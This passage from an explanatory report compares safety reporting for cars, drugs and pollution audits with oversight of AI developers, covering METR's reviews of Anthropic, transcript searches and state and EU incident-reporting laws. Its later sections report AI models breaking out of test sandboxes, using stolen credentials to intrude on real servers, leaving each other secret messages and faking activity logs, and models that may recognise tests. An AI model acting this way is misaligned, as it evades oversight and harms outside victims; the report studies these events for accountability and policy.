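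Accounts differ on whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" a federal investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise kept to the terms.

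The admission deserves more weight than the law firm's conclusion. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors, so it had the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the company it audits, and it did not interview the regulators. But a company may admit to a charge because a settlement is cheaper than a trial, and someone determined to hide the dragging would be unlikely to have sent NHTSA the full video an hour before filing the report. Most likely, Cruise's staff wanted to talk about the Nissan and hoped nobody would ask about the rest of the crash.

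### How Volkswagen passed the official tests

Volkswagen's deception was much more deliberate. In 2006 its engineers began designing a diesel engine for the United States, and found that they could not meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides with a car that enough people would buy. They wrote software that recognised the official laboratory test by its published driving pattern and kept emissions low while the test ran. On the road, the car emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States.

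Two official checks on cars already in use missed Volkswagen's cheating. Manufacturers ran one themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran the other, testing a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a note for Congress, points out that Europe's system relied more on government testing before sale and also missed the cheating. A government laboratory was no better than a manufacturer's at detecting the cheating as long as the car could recognise the test.

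The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, had heard that some European diesels passed their tests but were much dirtier on the road. It hired researchers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars in the United States. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes how the researchers put portable measuring equipment in the cars, drove them on ordinary roads in California, and took one nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the limit allowed, and another emitted 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, was able to meet the standard.

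Three cars were enough here because Volkswagen had put the software in every one of these cars, and because the excess emissions were far too large to be a measurement error. Three would be far too few to estimate the rate of a rare fault. The researchers succeeded by changing the test conditions. Certifying self-driving cars on a published course could have the same weakness, even if no manufacturer sets out to cheat, because engineers naturally tune a car to the test it has to pass.

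The road tests could not show why the emissions were high, and Volkswagen exploited that. For more than 18 months after the results came out in 2014, its staff gave regulators data and presentations that blamed innocent technical problems. They also presented a software update as an improvement, although it helped the cars recognise a test more reliably. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty* reports that the company later pleaded guilty to fraud, importing the cars with false statements, and obstructing justice by destroying documents.

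The penalties against Volkswagen announced in January 2017 totaled $4.3 billion, on top of earlier civil settlements worth more than $15 billion. The company also had to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it.

### What outsiders get wrong

Cruise's staff had reason to object to outsiders' early accounts of the October 2023 crash. The fire department's first statement said that rescuers had found a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle, but didn't mention the human-driven Nissan that was also involved. Early news articles blamed the Cruise car for the whole crash. By the next morning, Cruise had also given an incomplete account, which left out that its car had dragged the woman.

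The Nissan had gone by the time the fire crew arrived, so the fire department probably described what its crew found. Selective attention then amplified the error. Cruise counted 165 pieces of press coverage and more than 2,500 mentions on social media, its largest spike ever. A hit-and-run that didn't involve a robotaxi would seldom attract that much interest, so a collection of news stories will overrepresent robotaxi crashes.

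Witnesses can also be sincere but wrong about a cause. In 2020 NHTSA reviewed more than 200 complaints that Tesla cars had accelerated without the driver's input. It rejected a petition for a defect investigation in January 2021 because, in every case where it had data from the car, the data showed that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. The petitioner had bet on a fall in Tesla's share price, as Tesla immediately pointed out. The bet was a good reason to check the claim but didn't make it false, and NHTSA used the cars' data to decide.

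Coordinated campaigns can fill a complaint database with reports of events that never happened or opinions that nobody holds. The New York Attorney General's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments the Federal Communications Commission received on a 2017 internet proposal were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them, and one college student produced 7.7 million opposing the companies' position. Companies can evidently fake outsiders' reports as well as their own. Complaints about a car would be harder to fake in bulk if each had to identify the vehicle, time and place.

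### Lawyers and camera companies

Litigation can distort drug reports even if nobody lies. Stobaugh, Deepak and Ehrenpreis (2013), in *Alleged isotretinoin-associated inflammatory bowel disease*, examined reports to the FDA that linked an acne drug to a bowel disease. Lawyers had submitted 1,944 of the 2,214 reports, or 88 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent of reports across all drugs.

Lawyers' reports had multiplied the count by about eight, and only 270 reports would remain without them. A law firm that advertises for patients who took a certain drug and have a certain disease will find them, whether or not the drug caused the disease. This raises the disease's share of the drug's reports, which is what disproportionality analysis measures. Discarding these cases would be a mistake because the drug may have harmed some of the clients. An analyst can instead calculate the ratio with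 and without them, since the FDA's form records the reporter's occupation. Crash data need a similar field because a carmaker can also learn of a crash through a lawsuit.

School-bus camera companies have a financial interest in the violations they report. BusPatrol, the contractor in Austin, describes its programmes as "violator-funded", meaning that fines pay for the equipment. Newsday has reported that BusPatrol's share of the revenue in Suffolk County, New York, was about 45 per cent. Under such a contract, a vendor earns more if its staff send doubtful clips to the police. But it earns the same whoever is driving, so the incentive could inflate the total number of violations without singling out Waymo. In Austin, the district's police make the final decision on each clip. That is a useful safeguard, although a district that shares in the revenue also has some financial interest. Publishing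 the share of clips that the police reject would show how carefully the vendor and the police each screen them.

### Edited, staged and invented pictures

Real footage can mislead if part of it is left out. On the night of the crash, Cruise's chief executive had a four-second clip made that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman. Cruise apparently never showed the clip to regulators. A bystander could just as easily publish only the seconds in which a robotaxi looks bad.

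Staged tests can be hard for outsiders to verify. In 2022 Dan O'Dowd, whose company sells software to carmakers, released a video of a Tesla hitting child-sized dummies, apparently with Full Self-Driving on. Tesla's supporters disputed whether the system was on. Staged tests can be honest, and one exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. But outsiders need the uncut footage, the software version and enough detail to repeat the test, especially when the tester has a financial interest in the result.

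AI makes it easy to fabricate an entire image. In December 2025, a DoorDash customer in Austin complained that a driver had sent an apparently AI-generated photo of his order at his front door as proof of delivery. TechCrunch reported that DoorDash removed the driver's account. The customer could expose that fake by opening the door. A fake video of a robotaxi passing a school bus would be harder to disprove immediately, but it could be checked against the bus's route, the bus's cameras and the car's log. Because the company holds the log, it can usually refute a false accusation, but the public has to trust it to be honest when an accusation is true.

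### Why would a company reveal bad news?

Economists have an optimistic argument that companies will disclose bad news even when the law doesn't require it. Grossman (1981) developed it in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981) developed it independently in *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose five companies have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 crashes per million miles (invented numbers), and each knows its own rate and can prove it for free. If all of them stay silent, the public assumes each has the average rate, which is 3. The companies with rates of 1 and 2 would look better if they disclosed, so they do. The public now knows that the silent companies average 4, so the company with a rate of 3 discloses as well. The remaining two average 4.5, so the company with a rate of 4 discloses too. The public can then infer that the last company's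 rate is 5, even if it stays silent.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that this chain breaks if the audience can't tell whether a company has any information to disclose. Suppose there are ten companies, two at each rate, and only one of each pair has measured its crashes. The five that haven't measured have to stay silent. If the informed companies with rates of 4 and 5 also stay silent, the seven silent companies average about 3.4 (24 ÷ 7). Silence makes those two look safer than they are, so they have no reason to disclose. The informed company with a rate of 3 still discloses, because silence would make it look worse.

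This fits makers of Level 2 cars, who can plausibly say they don't hear about many crashes. It also fits Cruise's meeting with NHTSA, where the officials didn't know the car had moved again and so drew no conclusion from Cruise's silence about it.

It doesn't explain why most robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage, since they certainly know it. They may fear helping competitors, or they may have noticed that silence does them little harm. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the original argument in laboratory experiments. Senders often withheld bad results, and receivers were not suspicious enough of their silence. Journalists and regulators could correct for this by naming the companies that publish no mileage whenever they report the rates of those that do.

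### When does confession pay?

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, considered a company that has already broken a rule. Let F be the fine if the authorities catch it, p the chance that they do, and R a reduced fine for confessing. A company that cares only about money confesses if:

R < p × F

If a company faces a $1 million fine and a 10 per cent chance of detection, confessing saves it money on average when the reduced fine is below $100,000. If outside observation doubles the chance of detection to 20 per cent, the threshold doubles to $200,000. A reduced fine of $150,000 would therefore bring confessions only in the second case. Police notices and bus cameras can make companies more forthcoming even about events that no officer or camera recorded, because companies can't be sure which events went unrecorded.

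The discount need not weaken deterrence, because if R is just below p × F, a company deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay almost as much with the discount as without it. The regulator also saves the cost of investigating companies that confess.

The formula leaves out most of what a company like Cruise fears. Suppose that public knowledge of a violation would also cost the company $5 million in lost business. Silence then has an expected cost of $600,000 (a 10 per cent chance of losing $6 million), while confession costs at least $5 million. Even if the regulator waives the fine for confessing, the company does better by staying silent unless the chance of detection exceeds 83 per cent.

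An extra penalty for concealment can change that. Suppose a company caught hiding a violation also lost its permit, at a further cost of $50 million. Silence would then cost $5.6 million on average (10 per cent of $56 million), and confession would be cheaper as long as the reduced fine was below $600,000. The DMV's decision to cite misrepresentation as a separate ground for suspending Cruise therefore probably gave other companies a stronger incentive to confess than any of the fines did. To work, though, the penalty must apply only to hiding a fact, not to failing to notice it, or companies will overwhelm regulators with trivial details.

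The theory also treats a company as one person who weighs costs. At Cruise, engineers knew about the dragging, a paralegal wrote the reports, and executives focused on the press. A larger fine might not have helped the paralegal, but requiring an engineer who had studied the crash to sign the report probably would have.

### Do penalties teach companies not to look?

Whether a company can avoid both confession and punishment by collecting less data depends on what the law punishes. Suppose a company commits 50 violations a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of detection and a $1 million fine if detected, whether or not the company knew about it. Its expected fines are $5 million a year. Confessing to all 50 at $100,000 each would cost the same, so the company saves nothing by not knowing about them.

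A law that punishes companies only for failing to report events they know about gives them an incentive to know less. NHTSA's crash-reporting order works this way, because the duty to report begins when a company has notice of a crash. Publicity adds to the incentive, since Tesla topped the list of Level 2 crashes partly because of its extensive telematics. It is unknown whether any carmaker has limited its data for this reason. Companies also have good reasons to collect data, such as finding a fault before it leads to a recall or a death.

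Regulators can reduce the temptation by requiring the data, as California does with its recorders and as the NTSB wants for Level 2 crashes. They can also reward companies that look for their own violations. Under the EPA's audit policy, a company can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it promptly and corrects it.

Outsiders can also prevent a company from claiming it didn't know about a particular event, as when a California police officer gives the company a notice about one of its cars.

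## When does an outside audit give better evidence?

The law firm that investigated Cruise's 2023 crash read internal messages that no bystander could have obtained, but it was working for Cruise and its owner. In many audits, the auditor likewise sees the company's own records, but the company often chooses and pays the auditor, decides which records to hand over and controls what the auditor may publish.

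### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in Gujarat, India, measured how much that dependence can matter. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. Highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit since 1996. An auditor was supposed to visit each plant in three seasons, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the regulator.

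Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, though the system had strict formal rules. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported.

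The sample was all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit. A random draw left 240 plants under the usual system and put 233 under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings were.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant or the auditor.
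- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at some of the plants under the usual system. The researchers could then compare both groups of auditors with independent measurements:

| Pollutant readings within the legal limit | Usual system | New rules |
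|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

These figures are shares of readings, not plants, because auditors measured several pollutants at each plant. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 81 per cent.

The invented readings tended to fall just below the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors under the usual system put 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, a range that is legal but not suspiciously low. Repeat measurements put only 19 per cent there. Under the new rules, auditors put 39 per cent of plants in that range and repeat measurements put 14 per cent there, so some auditors were still distorting their results.

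About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts and many of them stayed above the limit. They had the most to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was slightly over.

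The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on the auditors. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimated effect from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think the extreme readings were real, because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

### Which part of the reform worked?

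It would be easy to conclude from Gujarat that companies should not pay their own auditors. The experiment can't establish that by itself, because every plant under the new rules got the random assignment, the central payment and the repeat measurements together. Duflo and colleagues did find some separate evidence about parts of the package:

- **The accuracy bonus** probably helped. When it began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But no group of plants got the bonus without the other changes, so this is weaker evidence than the main result.
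- **Repeat measurements** may have helped too. Under the usual system, auditors became more accurate after a college had recently rechecked one of their plants.
- **Better auditors** don't explain the result. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported 18 percentage points fewer compliant readings under the new rules.

Nobody can say how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. The measures plausibly depend on one another. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses its auditor, it can pick a lenient one. If nobody repeats the measurements, an auditor can collect the higher fee and still invent readings or take a bribe.

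Even under the reformed rules, about 30 per cent of plants filed no audit in a given year, much the same as under the usual system, and there were signs that especially dirty plants were among them. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls only for that day, much as Volkswagen's cars lowered their emissions when their software detected a test.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic's risk report

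An auditor of an AI company can check the company's arguments, search its incident records or test its models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has checked arguments made by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk that a model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that its tests were very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if those conclusions were wrong.

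METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included material missing from the public one. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because they trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

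Those judgements are compatible. A doctor can think a patient is probably healthy but that the tests were too poor to prove it. But METR's reason for agreeing will stop applying as models become more capable, so its judgement of July's models offers little reassurance about next year's.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have rated the monitoring too highly, and no user or bystander could have corrected the mistake.

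Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but kept its conclusions. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a reply to the main criticisms, though it had already conceded in its own report that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed. It has also announced deeper access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms for its future reviews.

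Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to appear. A veto is still a bad arrangement, because the public may never learn that a blocked review existed, and would then see only the reviews that companies could tolerate.

Reviews of this kind can improve what a company publishes. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined an earlier report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version and promised another review if the final changes materially affected METR's opinion.

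All these reviews give only indirect evidence of how a model behaves in public use. An auditor who finds a gap in a company's argument has shown that the company doesn't know something, but hasn't shown what the model does.

### More access, less to publish

In November, METR published the results of a much deeper look inside Anthropic, this time at how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

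The terms were better than in October in one respect, because METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. It used that right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

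Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing a faster way to build AI could be dangerous. But they also mean that readers have to take METR's word for much of the assessment. This matters more because METR wrote that much of the evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

One remedy, suggested by the Gujarat example, would be for a second evaluator to review the same confidential material, reach its own conclusion without consulting the first, and publish only whether it agreed. The public would learn whether the conclusion depended on who did the work, but still wouldn't see the evidence.

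Auditors can sometimes get deep access without heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. However, the exercise covered AI agents working inside the companies, not the products the public uses.

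### Checking the incident records

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts of what the models did.

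Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Preparing for an outside review therefore improved the company's own record before the reviewers had found anything.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

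This search is far better than the first, but finding four known incidents again is a modest test of it. A search with a 47 per cent chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 5 per cent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the result is strong evidence only against detection rates below about a half. Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like, and all of them came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search might be worse at finding other kinds of incident.

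An auditor could test the company's search by planting realistic fake incidents, of kinds the company doesn't expect, and counting how many it finds. The auditor could also read a random sample of the transcripts that the first scan discarded. If a sample of 3,000 contained no incidents, the auditor could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 discarded transcripts contained one. But with some 472 million discarded transcripts, that could still mean almost 472,000 with incidents. Random reading is therefore useful for finding common problems but nearly useless for very rare ones, for which planted incidents are the better test.

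Of the three kinds of audit, a check of the incident records can give the most direct evidence about behaviour in public use, but only if the records come from public use. These four incidents happened in tests, with models running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. To learn how a chatbot treats its users, an auditor would have to apply the same methods to users' conversations and would need a way to protect the users' privacy.

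### Testing the model directly

Independent testers watch the model themselves, so they don't have to rely on the company's account of what happened. In a hacking exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the internet connected. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

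The behaviour appeared in 21 per cent of runs, with a 95 per cent interval of about 11 to 35 per cent. This is good evidence from outside the company that the model can behave this way. The institute published its account on 4 August, and Anthropic's own analysis of the transcripts followed in October.

The 21 per cent figure can't be applied to ordinary use, because the testers set a hacking task and switched off the safeguards, and most people who use a released model do neither. Observers in airline cockpits have an advantage here because they watch ordinary flights. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to test the released product, with its safeguards on, using tasks drawn at random from real user requests. The tester would also have to disguise the test, because a model that recognises tests might behave better in them.

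### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on the company's employees, who know where the important records are and what they mean. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

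On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

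The researchers disputed this. Korbak wrote that the company had told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but had given no further details. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three described Balesni's work with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

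Neither side has published enough for an outsider to decide between their accounts. A company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who shares secrets improperly, even with an auditor, but it could also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext. Both accounts could be partly right if the researchers broke a rule while doing what they thought the investigation required.

The effect on future audits doesn't depend entirely on who is right. An employee who has seen a colleague lose their job after talking to METR may say less to the next auditor, and the three researchers said they feared that people at OpenAI would now speak less freely. Auditors could reduce the problem by making a written agreement with the company beforehand about what staff may tell them. The company could not then punish an employee for a conversation that stayed within the agreement, and could point to the specific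 term broken by anyone who went beyond it. Aviation's confidential schemes give pilots similar clarity about which reports are protected.

The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. A permanent monitor would depend less on what staff chose to disclose, but might come to share the staff's point of view. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

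### Who will choose the White House auditors?

At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

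| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

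The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the usual system. None of the dated commitments assigns anyone to repeat the auditor's work or requires the company to publish the results. The board committee is part of the company, even if it is independent of the managers. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

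The companies also have to hire auditors a month before they have to set the minimum standards, so an auditor who starts promptly may have no definite standard to audit against. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, had a legal limit for each pollutant, which is how the researchers could tell that so many readings were false.

Audits of AI developers need not be as bad as those in Gujarat, where hundreds of small plants were buying cheap audits and few people would have noticed one bad report. A firm that audits OpenAI or Google will work under much closer scrutiny and has a reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a market with few firms have more reason to protect their reputations. But they add that recent American experience suggests this isn't enough without oversight, citing concerns about biased credit ratings before the financial crisis.

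The companies could copy much of the Gujarat design without a new law. They could pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the auditors. Few auditors are qualified, so the outside body would draw from a short list, and each auditor would probably need to stay for several years because learning how a large AI company works takes time. A second team could then recheck a random part of each audit.

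Rechecking would work best for facts, such as whether a search of transcripts missed an incident or whether a test gives the same result when another team runs it. It would work less well for a judgement like "the risk of catastrophe is low". The colleges in Gujarat could check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again. No instrument can measure the risk of catastrophe, and two careful auditors could agree about it and both be wrong.

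## What must developers of AI models report, and who else can report?

A carmaker has to tell NHTSA if a crash involving its automation sends one person to hospital. In the United States, a company that makes a general-purpose AI model has to report an event only if it is far worse than that or very unusual. California was the first state to require any reports, and New York and Illinois have since adopted their own rules. The European Union's AI Act, which covers less severe events, had already passed in 2024.

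### What California counts as an incident

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
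- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
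- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

Only the item on deception covers near misses. If thieves copied a model's weights, the company would not have to report the theft as such until somebody was hurt.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report to Cal OES must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to give the model's version or number of users, so nobody could use these reports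 to calculate an incident rate or tie incidents to a particular release. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas carmakers must do so under NHTSA's order.

Under SB 53, California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but face no penalty under the law if they fail to do so.

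The public can't request the reports, but Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary every year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. No count of filings appears to be public yet. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The first summary may not show whether companies are complying, because the reporting threshold is so high that a year without reports would be expected even if every company obeyed the law.

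### The break-in that nobody had to report

SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told the August hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, and there was no sign of damage near $1 billion.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only deception in a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Later in August, METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring, so OpenAI arguably did have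 to report. OpenAI could reply that the episode did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and the law has no test for deciding whether it did.

The developer first decides in private whether an event qualifies. If it wrongly decides that the event doesn't, Cal OES may never learn of it. In this case, the victim, Hugging Face, detected the intrusion and published an account of it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. If a model misbehaved only inside its developer's network, there would be no outside victim to report it.

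On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI asked California for stronger rules 18 days later (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In November, California's governor announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting and mandatory independent oversight, but these are not yet law (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Trust but Verify* that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One modest change would be to require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers, whether or not anyone is hurt.

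### New York, Illinois and federal law

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident exactly as California does, but gives developers 72 hours to report one. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. This trigger is better than California's "discovering" because a company can't delay the deadline by postponing a formal decision. It is still more lenient than NHTSA's crash order, under which a customer's allegation can be enough to require a report.

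Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). No federal law has replaced these state rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. California and New York both allow their agencies to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule, if one is adopted.

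### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes a single death, serious harm to one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI may have caused the incident directly or indirectly. In draft guidance from September 2025, the European Commission gave the example of indirect harm that results when a doctor acts on a system's wrong analysis.

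Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Article 72 requires them to keep collecting data on how these systems perform in use. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2027 for uses like hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

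Most chatbots are not high-risk systems in this sense. But Article 55 requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets the deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has refused. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of reportable events, so it comes closer than SB 53 to covering the attack on Hugging Face.

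| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Article 73 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must file | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Makers of high-risk systems | Signatories with the most capable models |
| Can the public report? | Yes | Yes | Anyone can complain to a national authority | No channel in the code |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining, or reasonably believing, that it happened | Becoming aware of it | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
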